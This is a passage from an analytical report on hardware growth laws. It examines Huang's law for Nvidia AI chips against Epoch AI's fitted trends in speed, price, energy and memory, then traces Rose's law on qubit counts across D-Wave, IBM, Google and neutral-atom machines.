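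Sparsity has a different weakness, because the rated speed includes work that the chip skips. The H100 is rated at 4,000 trillion operations a second, but it performs only 2,000 trillion and skips the rest, which are multiplications by zero. A customer whose model does not fit the two-in-four pattern gets at most 2,000 trillion. Nvidia could allow patterns with more zeros, but it can count the current doubling only once.

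Even the speed without sparsity is hard to reach in some kinds of work. When a language model writes an answer for one user, the chip must read all the weights from memory for each token (a word or part of a word), and it uses each weight in only one multiplication. Memory speed therefore limits the chip's speed. Dally's slides give 250 gigabytes a second for the 2012 chip and 3,400 for the H100, a 14-fold gain over the decade in which peak arithmetic rose a thousandfold. Serving many users at once lets the chip use each weight several times per read and run closer to its peak, but each user waits longer.

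Complex instructions, the second-largest factor, can also add little more. According to Dally, overhead takes about 11 per cent of the energy in the GPUs Nvidia now ships. Removing all of it would allow only about 12 per cent more arithmetic for the same energy. The 31-fold gain therefore includes a one-off factor of 12.5. The remaining factor of 2.5 came from the manufacturing process over ten years, which is equivalent to doubling every seven and a half years.

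Nvidia has done much better than that since 2017, partly by favouring the tensor cores. From the V100 to the B200, plain 32-bit speed rose fourfold, while 16-bit tensor speed rose nearly 18-fold. Nvidia has also used larger packages and more power, both of which cost money.

### Hruska's objection

Joel Hruska, a technology journalist, argued in ExtremeTech in 2020 that Huang's law does not exist. The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the history of chips, sets out his reasons. He wrote that Huang's law cannot exist independently of Moore's law, and that eight years of data were not enough to establish a law. He also thought manufacturers had been making the easy improvements, which would run out. He proposed waiting until 2030 to see whether the trend still held.

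The Chip Letter replies that the law depends only partly on Moore's law, since most of Dally's factors come from sources other than manufacturing. But Dally's figure of 2.5 understates manufacturing's contribution, because it measures only efficiency, and smaller transistors also made room for new circuits. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. Without that elevenfold increase, Nvidia would have had far less space for tensor cores, so Hruska was largely right that Huang's law depends on Moore's law.

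His complaint about the short record is weaker now that the series covers fourteen years. The argument about low-hanging fruit has held up best, and Dally more or less concedes it when he says that some of the easy gains "have been mined".

Nvidia argues that the particular sources of improvement don't matter, because redesigning the whole system will keep producing new ones. Slashdot's *Nvidia's Huang Says His AI Chips Are Improving Faster Than Moore's Law* reproduces a January 2025 interview in which Huang said that a company that builds the chip, system, software libraries and algorithms together "can innovate across the entire stack". On this view, a growth law with many sources should outlast one that depends on shrinking transistors.

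Dally shows good evidence that software contributes, using results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long systems take to train standard models. Better software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times faster than in its first submission. Two and a half years after that submission, the H100 was up to 6.7 times faster than the A100's first result. Dividing 6.7 by 2.5 suggests that the new chip itself made training about 2.7 times faster, somewhat less than the 3.2-fold increase in rated speed.

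However, software improvements of this kind are limited. A program that uses 30 per cent of a chip's peak speed can become at most 3.3 times faster on that chip, unless someone finds a way to do less arithmetic. Better algorithms reduce the arithmetic, but they would also speed up a competitor's chips. The Chip Letter mostly excludes such algorithms from Huang's law.

The argument from the whole system also doesn't show how fast performance will improve. Engineers may well keep finding improvements for decades without doubling performance every year. NVIDIA now describes the data centre, rather than the single server, as "the unit of compute", and the wider the system, the easier it is to find a measure that has doubled. Tuomi made the same complaint about Moore's law.

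The Chip Letter proposes a weaker law, in which AI hardware improves faster than Moore's law but at a declining rate. This is more plausible than a permanent doubling every year, but much less useful for forecasting because it doesn't specify how quickly the rate will decline.

### The test on Blackwell and Rubin

Nvidia has released two generations since the H100, which allows an out-of-sample test of the thousandfold version of Huang's law. Doubling every year from 4,000 trillion operations a second in 2022 gives 16,000 trillion in 2024 and 64,000 trillion in 2026. Dally's 2024 slides list the Blackwell B200 at 20,000 trillion, which is 25 per cent above the forecast. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026) lists Rubin at 50,000 trillion, which is 22 per cent below it. Rubin is selling in volume, and Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin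 generates $20 billion* (2026) reports its sales for a single quarter.

By the standard of Dally's chart, the law has held up well. But both new chips use 4-bit numbers and have two dies in a package (Wccftech confirms the two dies for Rubin). The table separates these changes. It gives speeds in trillions of operations per second for a whole package, and the 8-bit and 16-bit figures for the B200 are from Epoch AI.

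| | Highest rating | 8-bit, no sparsity | 16-bit, no sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022, one die) | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| B200 (2024, two dies) | 20,000 | 4,500 | 2,200 |
| Rubin (2026, two dies) | 50,000 | 17,500 | 4,000 |
| Gain per package, 2022 to 2026 | 12.5-fold | 8.8-fold | 4-fold |
| Gain per die, 2022 to 2026 | 6.3-fold | 4.4-fold | 2-fold |

The highest rating per package doubled every 1.1 years. In 16-bit, speed per package doubled every two years and speed per die only every four. The 8-bit figures fall in between, with speed per die doubling every 1.9 years. Nvidia has clearly concentrated on the shorter formats, so the 16-bit column understates progress for customers who can use them. None of the fixed-format columns shows speed doubling every year, even per package.

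Dally admits that with the second die "we kind of cheated a little bit", and says in the same lecture that the 5,000-fold gain is really 2,500-fold. His 2024 breakdown attributes a factor of 32 to number formats, 12.5 to complex instructions, 3 to the manufacturing process, 2 to sparsity and 2 to die size, which multiply to 4,800. Without number formats, sparsity and the second die, the gain is 37.5-fold in twelve years, or a doubling every 2.3 years. The same slides show a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, a quarter of the gain in speed, so the power used by one package must have risen about fourfold since 2012.

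Nvidia's comparison of Rubin with Blackwell also needs care, because it uses a lower figure for Blackwell than Dally's chart does. SiliconANGLE reports that Rubin is five times as fast at inference (running a trained model), at 50 petaflops against 10. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. Dally's chart puts Blackwell at 20 petaflops because it includes sparsity, which the lower figure excludes. Compared with Dally's figure, which is the one in the Huang's law series, Rubin is 2.5 times as fast after two years. For training, Wccftech gives Rubin 35 petaflops, 3.5 times Blackwell's speed.

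Nvidia now sells Blackwell and Rubin mainly as racks of 72 packages. Dally lists the Blackwell rack at 1.4 exaflops for inference, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives 3.6 exaflops for the Rubin rack. The gain is again about 2.5-fold, since the number of packages is the same. But the Blackwell rack is about 45 times as fast as Nvidia's H100 server, which had eight GPUs and 32 petaflops. A factor of nine comes from having more GPUs and only a factor of five from faster packages.

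The gain can also be smaller when measured across a whole data centre. Wright (2024), in *NVIDIA Blackwell architecture for AI factory*, claims a 1,000-fold increase in AI computing in eight years, which matches the step from the P100 to the B200. Using Nvidia's data for the same eight years, the investment firm BOND shows a data centre becoming only 225 times as fast, because the number of GPUs falls from 46,000 to 11,000, which cancels about three-quarters of the gain per package.

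Benchmark results for Rubin came out in November 2026. In MLPerf's training tests, the Rubin rack was up to twice as fast as one with Blackwell Ultra, the improved Blackwell of 2025, according to NVIDIA (2026). *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports more than ten times the previous generation's throughput per watt on inference for AI agents. That agrees with Nvidia's promise in July of about ten times as many tokens per megawatt, reported in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026).

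A tenfold gain in inference is possible with only 2.5 times the peak arithmetic because generating text depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. The size of the gain also depends on how quickly each user must get an answer. A system can produce far more tokens in total if it handles many users together and lets them wait, so a system with slower memory and links does worse on a test that requires fast answers. Tokens per watt at a given response time may well matter more to customers than peak speed, but Nvidia has no ten-year series for this measure comparable to Dally's.

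## Epoch AI's fitted trends: the speed, price and energy use of AI chips

Dally's series contains seven chips, all from Nvidia. Epoch AI fits its trends to many more chips, from several manufacturers, and mostly keeps to a single number format. It finds steady improvement, but much slower than doubling every year.

| Study | Quantity | Chips | Years | Doubling time in years (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
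| 2022 | 32-bit speed per dollar | 470 | 2006–2021 | 2.5 (2.2–2.7) |
| 2023 | 32-bit speed | 45 | 2010–2023 | 2.3 (2.1–2.6) |
| 2023 | 32-bit speed per dollar | 33 | 2010–2023 | 2.1 (1.6–2.9) |
| 2023 | 32-bit speed per watt | 43 | 2010–2023 | 3.0 (2.7–3.3) |
| 2023 | Memory capacity | 47 | 2010–2023 | 4 (3–6) |
| 2023 | Memory bandwidth | 47 | 2010–2023 | 4 (3–5) |
| 2026 | Performance per dollar spent | 24 | 2023–2025 | 1.7 (1.4–2.3) |

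The ranges are 95 per cent intervals for the 2022 study and 90 per cent intervals for the others, and none is a prediction interval.

### GPU prices from 2006 to 2021

Earlier estimates of how fast GPU price-performance improves differed widely. Epoch AI lists a 2018 estimate with a doubling time of 1.5 years and a 2019 estimate with a doubling time of 4.4 years, both for 32-bit speed. Over ten years, the faster rate gives about a 100-fold gain and the slower one about a fivefold gain.

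For its 2022 study, Epoch merged two existing data sets and dropped all GPUs from before 2006 because it could not check their speeds against data sheets. Across the remaining 470 models from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years.

The rate depended on which GPUs Epoch included. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known AI systems, and 2.95 years for the 57 that offered the best value in the month of their release. Epoch suspected that the first figure partly reflected richer laboratories buying better GPUs. If researchers move from mid-range GPUs to the best ones, the chips they use improve faster than chips in general.

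Epoch settled on about 2.5 years and called anything below two years or above three implausible. Its 2026 estimate is 1.7 years, but for a different measure.

### Speed and energy use in a fixed format

The 2023 study narrowed the sample to accelerators used in notable AI experiments. Prices were the hardest data to establish. Google did not sell its TPUs at the time, so Epoch AI estimated their prices from Google's rental prices, assuming a profit margin of 40 per cent. The estimated doubling time for price-performance is therefore imprecise, with a range of 1.6 to 2.9 years.

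Epoch based its energy figures on each chip's thermal design power, the heat its cooling system must be able to remove. Speed doubled every 2.3 years but speed per watt doubled only every three years, so the power of a typical accelerator must have doubled about every ten years.

The best chips did better than that in 16-bit arithmetic. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, estimates that their energy efficiency doubles every two years and lists Nvidia's H100 at 1.4 trillion operations a second per watt. Blackwell is a little behind this trend. It performs 2,500 trillion operations a second at about 1,200 watts, the power that Dally's figures imply, which is 2.1 trillion per watt. The trend would have reached about 2.5 trillion by mid-2024, when Blackwell was released.

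These rates leave out the gains from changing number format, which were large but happened once. On the same chip, 16-bit tensor cores were on average about eight times as fast as ordinary 32-bit circuits, a gain that takes seven years at the usual rate. Which chip looks best also depends on the format. In the 2023 data, an AMD gaming card offered the most 32-bit speed per dollar, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 did about ten times as many 4-bit operations per dollar.

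Epoch's current trend for speed in a fixed 16-bit format is growth of 36 per cent a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years, the same rate as in the 2023 study. Chips released since that study allow an out-of-sample test. At that rate, speed should have grown about 2.4-fold between the H100 in September 2022 and Blackwell Ultra in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's chip list, it grew 2.5-fold in 16-bit but only 1.2-fold in 32-bit.

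The 32-bit speed of AMD's chips, by contrast, rose 3.3-fold between the MI250X of 2021 and the MI325X of 2024, an equally long period. The 32-bit trend may therefore still describe the industry, but it no longer describes Nvidia, which has focused on shorter formats. The 16-bit result also makes the trend look somewhat better than it should, because Blackwell Ultra has two dies and the H100 has one.

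### The revised estimate for price-performance

The 2022 and 2023 studies counted each chip model once, however many units the manufacturer sold, so a chip that almost nobody bought influenced the trend line as much as the H100. The 2026 series divides the combined performance of each quarter's chips by the money spent on them, which in effect weights each chip by its share of spending. Price-performance grew by 49 per cent a year in this series, compared with 37 per cent, a doubling every 2.2 years, in Epoch's earlier estimate. The earlier figure lies just inside the new range of 36 to 66 per cent, so the new data do not clearly rule it out.

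The next table shows where the growth came from. Its averages and shares follow from the spending and performance Epoch AI lists for each group of chips. An H100 at its 2025 price counts as 1, and spending is in constant 2025 dollars.

| Quarter | Performance per dollar | Spending (billion dollars) | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 4 | 0% |
| 2024 Q1 | 0.94 | 22 | 0% |
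| 2024 Q3 | 1.03 | 32 | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 39 | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | 42 | 47% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 43 | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 51 | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.33 | 60 | 79% |

The average more than doubled almost entirely because buyers switched from the H100, at about 1, to the Blackwell GB200 and then the GB300, at 2.33. Epoch gives most chips one price for the whole period, so the GB200's figure rises only from 1.72 to 1.76, because of the adjustment for inflation. The H100 is an exception, with a price that Epoch lowers from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

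Some of the switching happened for reasons other than better technology. Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China under American export rules, and it offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for a tenth of all spending at the end of 2024 and had disappeared from the data a year later. Without the H20, the average for the last quarter of 2024 would have been 1.40 instead of 1.29.

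Google's chips raise a similar problem. Epoch values them at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but values Nvidia's at the sale price, which includes a large profit. This partly explains why the TPU v6e scores 5.88. If TPUs take a larger share of the market, the average will rise even if no chip improves.

### What a single step shows

The growth rate of 49 per cent a year comes from one change of chip generation. A log-linear fit to Epoch's first eight quarters, up to the end of 2024, gives growth of only 19 per cent a year, or a doubling every four years. That line reaches 1.34 at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 2.33. Adding the four quarters of 2025 to the fit raises the estimated growth rate to 49 per cent.

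The rise slowed to 2 to 3 per cent in the last quarter of the series. Blackwell had 79 per cent of spending by then, so few customers were left to switch. Growth will probably stay low until buyers move to Rubin in large numbers, and then jump again.

The long-run rate depends on how large such steps are and how often they occur, and one step is too little data to estimate either well. The published range probably understates the uncertainty, because it comes from resampling the same 12 quarters, which contain only one step.

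A comparison over a longer period gives some support to the higher rate. Epoch calculates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore grew 37-fold in a little over nine years, or 47 per cent a year.

However, the 200-fold figure must rely on the GB300's 4-bit speed, because the gain in 16-bit is only about 130-fold. In 16-bit, the GB300 is 24 times better value, and the growth rate is 40 per cent a year. The 4-bit and 16-bit figures both include a one-time gain from the introduction of tensor cores in 2017. So 49 per cent a year is probably too high a long-run rate for a customer whose work stays in one format.

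### The computing power of all chips sold

The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, much faster than price-performance. According to Epoch AI, it was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT.

Epoch's spending data show that higher spending drove the 2023 surge in AI computing power. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024, spending on AI chips rose almost sixfold while performance per dollar rose by 3 per cent. Better chips contributed more than higher spending in the year to the end of 2025, when performance per dollar rose 1.8-fold and spending rose 1.6-fold.

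Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence of this, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations.

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reports a faster rate of 3.3-fold a year, but this is the growth in total available capacity since 2022, so it includes the surge.

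### Memory and the links between chips

When a language model writes for a single user, memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed far more than arithmetic does. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100 at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with memory that delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Each 16-bit weight is two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip performs about 3.35 trillion operations a second, a third of one per cent of its peak.

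Memory capacity matters too. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, more than the 80 gigabytes of an H100, so its owner must split it across at least two chips. Those chips must exchange intermediate results over links that are slower than their memory. Nvidia's NVLink carries 900 gigabytes a second to and from an H100, about a quarter of the speed of the chip's memory.

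PCI Express, the standard link between a processor and its accelerators, is slower still. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, its speed doubled every six years, from 32 gigabytes a second in 2011 to 128 in 2023.

In that study, memory capacity and bandwidth (the rate at which data moves in and out of memory) doubled every four years, while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. Engineers call this growing gap the memory wall. If those rates lasted ten years, arithmetic would become about 20 times faster, while memory capacity and bandwidth would grow less than sixfold.

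The memory trend has forecast poorly out of sample, because memory has improved faster than the trend predicted. The B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory, and its bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes a second is 2.4 times the H100's. Epoch dates the two chips 18 months apart, and a four-year doubling time would have given a factor of 1.3. The B200's 16-bit arithmetic is 2.2 times as fast as the H100's, so memory has kept up with arithmetic. One reason is that a package with two dies has room for more memory around them.

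Some designers avoid the problem by storing the weights on the chip itself. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the case for more fine grained tracking of compute for ai*, gives the example of Groq's LPU, which moves data at 150 trillion bytes a second, almost 20 times as fast as the B200. But this kind of memory takes up a lot of silicon, so each chip holds little and a large model needs many chips. Trends in ordinary memory don't apply to such chips, and a trend in FLOP/s would miss their main advantage.

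### The Inference Performance Index

To address this, Epoch introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026. The index combines arithmetic speed with memory and communication between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). It covers inference, where slow memory reduces performance most.

Over the past year, inference improved faster than arithmetic, although the memory wall might suggest the opposite. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index to all the chips sold so far and found that their capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

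The difference between new and old chips must be larger than these totals show, because the totals include the old chips. For every unit of capacity that existed at the start of the year, new chips added 3.6 units of inference capacity and 1.6 units of 8-bit computing power. Per unit of 8-bit computing power, they were therefore about 2.25 times as good at running agents as the older chips, so FLOP/s understates their improvement.

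Agents gain so much because each step becomes part of the input to the next. The input can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the chips must store and reread intermediate results for all of them. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurements on recorded sessions of coding agents. The Rubin rack produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the Blackwell Ultra rack, although its chips have far less than 30 times the arithmetic speed.

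That is the largest gain Nvidia found at any setting, and it comes from one model. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result when Nvidia published it in August. Software also contributed to the gain. One technique uses separate groups of GPUs for reading the input and for writing the answer, so that neither task delays the other. Another sends each request to a GPU that already holds the relevant intermediate results.

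A 4.6-fold gain in one year is too little evidence to establish a growth law. The gain coincides with the arrival of racks that link 72 GPUs closely together, and Epoch expects the pace to slow.

### Estimates of the limits

Two studies have estimated the limits of improvement. In *Predicting GPU Performance* (Epoch, 2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu modelled a GPU's speed from its transistor size and number of cores, assuming that transistors cannot shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom. They projected that GPU speed would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second.

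The bottom of that range was too low. In Epoch AI's list, AMD's MI300X reached 160 trillion in December 2023, and the Chinese BR100 had reached 260 trillion in August 2022, before the forecast came out. The top of the range is six times the MI300X's figure. At the usual rate, that increase would take about six years, so chips would reach the limit around 2030, within the predicted period.

But the limit may not matter much for AI. It applies to 32-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia has almost stopped improving, and manufacturers can put more dies in a package after transistors stop shrinking. More dies cost more and use more power, so the speed of a package would keep rising for longer than its price-performance.

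In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton split the gains of several kinds of specialised chip, including graphics processors, video decoders and Bitcoin miners, into the part due to better transistors and the part due to better design. They concluded that much of the gain came from transistors, and that design would yield less and less once the number of transistors stopped growing. They assumed in their projections that the 5 nm process would be the last.

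Manufacturing continued past 5 nm, so their date for the limit was wrong. Their argument about design has held up much better. Nvidia's K20X, from 2012, performed about 0.56 trillion operations a second per billion transistors at 32-bit precision. The H100 performs about 12.5 trillion at 16-bit precision, a 22-fold improvement that came mostly from tensor cores and the shorter number format. Rubin performs about 11.9 trillion at 16-bit precision, slightly less than the H100.

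At 8-bit precision, however, Rubin is about twice as fast per transistor as the H100. Since 2022, Nvidia has therefore increased speed per transistor only by favouring number formats with fewer bits. Few formats remain below 4 bits, so further growth in speed will depend mostly on having more transistors.

### What the doubling time does to AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress often depend on how much computing a given sum of money will buy. A prominent example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, known as the biological anchors report. Cotra estimated how much computation would be needed to train a transformative AI system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then asked when someone could afford it.

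The answer depends on algorithms, budgets and the price of computing. For the price, Cotra assumed that performance per dollar "is doubling roughly once every 2.5 years around 2025", as Epoch AI quotes the report. Epoch's 2022 study found almost exactly that rate.

Over ten years, the amount of computing the same money buys grows 16-fold if it doubles every 2.5 years and 59-fold if it doubles every 1.7 years, so the faster rate gives 3.7 times as much. The 2026 estimate alone leaves a wide range, since growth of 36 per cent a year gives a 22-fold gain over a decade and 66 per cent gives about 160-fold.

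How far this moves a forecast date depends on spending. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. At fivefold a year, developers make up a factor of 3.7 in about ten months, so while budgets grow this fast, an error in the chip trend barely changes the forecast date.

If budgets stopped growing, the same error would matter a great deal. A 59-fold gain in chips' value for money would take 14.7 years with a doubling time of 2.5 years, compared with ten years at the faster rate.

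Budget growth will have to slow at some point. If budgets kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $28 trillion in ten years. Choosing 1.7 or 2.5 years could therefore move the date in a forecast that reaches into the 2030s by several years.

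## Rose's law: the number of qubits on a chip

Under Rose's law, the number of qubits on a quantum chip doubles every year or, in a later version, every 18 months. It is named after Geordie Rose, a co-founder of the Canadian company D-Wave, whose machines provide most of the early data.

### A forecast from one qubit

When the investor Steve Jurvetson first backed D-Wave in 2003, the company had one working qubit. Rose told him that it would have two within six months, and that the number in a scalable design should double every year. Jurvetson called this Rose's law because it reminded him of Moore's 1965 forecast, as he explains in *Rose's Law for quantum computers* (steve.blog, 2012), although Rose had only one data point and Moore had five.

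Both men had a stake in the forecast. Henderson and MacCormack report in *D-Wave Systems* that Jurvetson's firm led a $7 million investment in the company in June 2003, and he sat on D-Wave's board for 17 years. The law also became a company target. Brewster (2014) in *Rose's Law* quotes Vern Brownell, then D-Wave's chief executive, as saying that the company would quadruple its qubits every two years, "more or less like clockwork".

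The 18-month version came later. In steve.blog's *Scaling quantum computing 17 years of Rose's Law* (2020), Jurvetson estimated that the qubit count had doubled every year for the first decade and every two years since 2013. A single line fitted to all 17 years gave a doubling time of about 18 months. He preferred not to make much of the apparent slowdown, because he knew of no specific reason for a break in 2013. In *Rose vs Moore*, O'Shea (2021) states the law as a doubling every two years.

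Starting from one qubit, these versions give about 131,000, 2,600 and 360 qubits after 17 years. D-Wave's 2020 machine had about 5,000.

### D-Wave's machines

D-Wave's main products are quantum annealers. An annealer encodes an optimisation problem in the strengths of the connections between its qubits, then lets the qubits settle towards a low-energy state that corresponds to a good answer. These qubits are easier to produce in large numbers because they do not have to carry out long sequences of precise gates, so their count is not comparable with that of a general-purpose machine.

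The 2007 figure in the table is from Ezratty, the next five are from PostQuantum's *Quantum Computing Companies*, and the last is from D-Wave (2025).

| Year | Machine | Qubits (approximate) | Doubling time since the previous machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Calypso (prototype) | 4 | – |
| 2011 | D-Wave One | 128 | 0.8 years |
| 2013 | D-Wave Two | 512 | 1.0 years |
| 2015 | D-Wave 2X | 1,000 | 2.1 years |
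| 2017 | D-Wave 2000Q | 2,048 | 1.9 years |
| 2020 | Advantage | 5,000 | 2.3 years |
| 2025 | Advantage2 | 4,400 | count fell |

Rose's law did very well for ten years for a forecast that started from a single qubit. Doubling every year from 2003 gives 256 qubits in 2011 and 1,024 in 2013, twice what D-Wave had each time. But its forecast of 4,096 qubits for 2015 was four times the actual number, and by 2020 it was 26 times too high. Brownell's 2014 promise also failed its first test. Quadrupling from 512 would have produced 2,048 qubits in 2015, but D-Wave reached that number two years late.

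The 18-month rate falls between the fast early growth and the slower growth of the second half. A log-linear fit to the six machines up to 2020 gives a doubling every 15 months. Without the 4-qubit prototype, the same calculation gives 21 months. The starting count is also debatable, because D-Wave showed a 16-qubit chip in February 2007 and announced one with 28 qubits that November. Starting from 28 qubits instead of 4 lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to 20.

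### The forecast for 2026

D-Wave launched the Advantage in September 2020. Doubling every 18 months means four doublings in six years, so a successor on the trend would have had about 80,000 qubits by the autumn of 2026. Doubling every two years would have given about 40,000.

The Advantage's successor, the Advantage2, has about 4,400 qubits. D-Wave released it in May 2025, and Qbitoro's *D-Wave Quantum Stock (QBTS)* still listed it as the company's current annealer in November 2026. In October 2026, D-Wave (2026) announced the delivery of one to Italy. The 18-month forecast was therefore about 18 times too high. A series that counts only the highest number of qubits so far would stay at the Advantage's 5,000 and hide the fall, but the forecast would still be 16 times too high.

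D-Wave gave up Rose's pace soon after launching the Advantage. In its roadmap, D-Wave (2021) promised a successor with more than 7,000 qubits for 2023 or 2024. That would have been a 40 per cent increase in three or four years, or a doubling every six to eight years. From 2025, the company planned "focused growth in qubit connectivity", meaning more connections per qubit.

D-Wave then missed even the lower target. When it announced a 1,200-qubit prototype in early 2024, it still expected the full machine to have 7,000 qubits. By November it had finished testing a processor with 4,400. In that month's announcement, chief development officer Trevor Lanting credited a "strategic decision" to concentrate on connectivity and coherence.

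### How a smaller annealer can be better

The qubit count is a poor guide to how large a problem an annealer can handle, because each qubit connects directly to only a few others. If a variable in the problem must interact with more variables than one qubit can reach, the user has to join several qubits into a chain that acts as one. In the most demanding case, where every variable interacts with every other, each chain must be long enough to connect to all the others, so a problem with twice as many variables needs about four times as many qubits.

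The step from the 2000Q to the Advantage shows how much connectivity can increase the size of the problems a chip can hold. According to D-Wave's *Accelerating Groundbreaking Scientific Discoveries with Quantum-Powered Research* (2024), the 2000Q could hold 64 variables that all interact, and the Advantage could hold 180. The extra qubits alone would have raised the limit to only about 100. The rest of the gain came from a new layout that connected each qubit to 15 others instead of 6.

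The Advantage2 connects each qubit to 20 others. Like the Advantage, it has more than 40,000 connections, but among fewer qubits. D-Wave also lists twice the coherence time and a quarter of the noise. In the company's own tests, the new processor solved a range of problems, including some from materials science, 25,000 times faster than the Advantage. This speedup on selected problems is a poor guide to performance on others, but a customer with one of the selected problems would choose the Advantage2 despite its fewer qubits.

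### IBM, Google and Rigetti

IBM was still keeping to Rose's original pace in 2023, about ten years after D-Wave's growth had slowed. It put a 5-qubit general-purpose machine online in 2016 and announced the 1,121-qubit Condor in December 2023, which is a doubling almost exactly every year. The last steps followed a schedule that IBM had published in 2020, with 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023. In March 2023, when IBM had reached 433 qubits, Ezratty wrote that "the exponential is perfect", but that it was not enough to create useful systems.

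IBM seems to have reached the same conclusion. It introduced Heron, a 133-qubit processor with lower gate errors, alongside Condor, and based its next systems on Heron. A revised Heron in 2024 had 156 qubits, and the Nighthawk processor of 2025 had 120. IBM had planned a machine with more than 4,000 qubits for 2025 but dropped it. If the number of qubits had doubled every year after Condor, it would have reached about 9,000 by the end of 2026.

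IBM's newer targets use different units. Its 2025 roadmap calls for a machine in 2029 with 200 logical qubits that can run 100 million gates.

Google's qubit count has grown slowly. Its Bristlecone chip of 2018 had 72 qubits, but Ezratty notes that Google hardly used it. Google ran its best-known experiment in 2019 on Sycamore, which had 53 qubits, and returned to 72 in 2022. Willow, from December 2024, has 105. The increase from 72 to 105 took almost seven years, and at that rate the count would take more than 12 years to double.

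Rigetti, a smaller American company, announced a 128-qubit chip in 2018. In 2023, Ezratty reported that it had reached 80 qubits. Rigetti reached 84 in 2024, then in 2025 released a 36-qubit machine that joined four small chips and made fewer errors. The 108-qubit machine it planned next would still have fewer qubits than the chip it announced in 2018.

Some builders of superconducting quantum computers have kept increasing the number of qubits. Fujitsu and the Japanese research institute RIKEN introduced a 256-qubit machine in 2025 and planned a 1,000-qubit machine for 2026.

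### Neutral atoms

The fastest recent growth in qubit counts has come from neutral-atom machines, in which each qubit is a single uncharged atom held by a tightly focused laser beam. Atoms of the same element are identical, so no one has to manufacture the qubits, but a larger array needs more laser power and better optics.

A Harvard-led group controlled 51 atoms in 2017. In 2023, Atom Computing announced an array with 1,180 qubits, slightly more than Condor. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology held 6,100 atoms in 2025. From 2017 to 2025, the number of atoms therefore doubled about every 14 months, faster than the 18-month version of Rose's law.

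The 6,100 neutral atoms did not form a working computer. The researchers kept the atoms' quantum states intact for about 13 seconds and operated on them individually, but did not run two-qubit gates across the array. Switching to neutral atoms could keep Rose's law going, much as people kept Moore's law going by changing what they counted, but it would mean counting qubits that were not part of a working computer. Combining all types of hardware would not keep the law going, because D-Wave already had 5,000 qubits in 2020, and 6,100 is only 22 per cent more.

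Complete neutral-atom computers have grown more slowly than the arrays. Magne, which Atom Computing and Microsoft are building in Denmark, was due to start operating around the end of 2026 with about 1,200 physical qubits, only slightly more than the 2023 array. It is meant to provide about 50 logical qubits.

D-Wave's annealer probably still has the most qubits of any machine on sale in 2026. Proctor and colleagues' tests of general-purpose machines showed that a higher qubit count does not mean a more capable computer.

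### When builders stopped pursuing the count

Rose's law failed when the companies behind the trend stopped treating the number of qubits as their main goal. IBM is the clearest case. It had just built a 1,121-qubit chip and could presumably have built a bigger one, but it chose smaller chips because more qubits would have added little while gate errors ruined long computations. Five years earlier, *Next Steps in Quantum Computing* (Martonosi and Roetteler, 2018) had described the choice between adding qubits at a constant error rate and reducing errors at a constant number of qubits. Martonosi and Roetteler expected some combination of the two to be more useful than a higher count alone.

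The evidence from D-Wave is more mixed. Lanting described the smaller processor as a choice, but he did so after the company had missed its target of 7,000 qubits, when it had an incentive to present the shortfall as a strategy. The 2021 roadmap is better evidence because it gave priority to connectivity before D-Wave missed the target.

Technical difficulty probably also contributed. The Next Platform's *D-Wave Pushes Back At Critics, Shows Off Aggressive Quantum Roadmap* (2025) reports that D-Wave's chief executive, Alan Baratz, saw some room for more qubits on a single chip but said that much faster growth would require linking several chips. The links would have to preserve coherence, and the system would need fewer control lines per qubit, although D-Wave already runs 5,000 qubits with only 200 lines. The company still aims for 100,000 qubits and plans its next generation, Advantage3,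 for about 2028, so the count may well start rising again.

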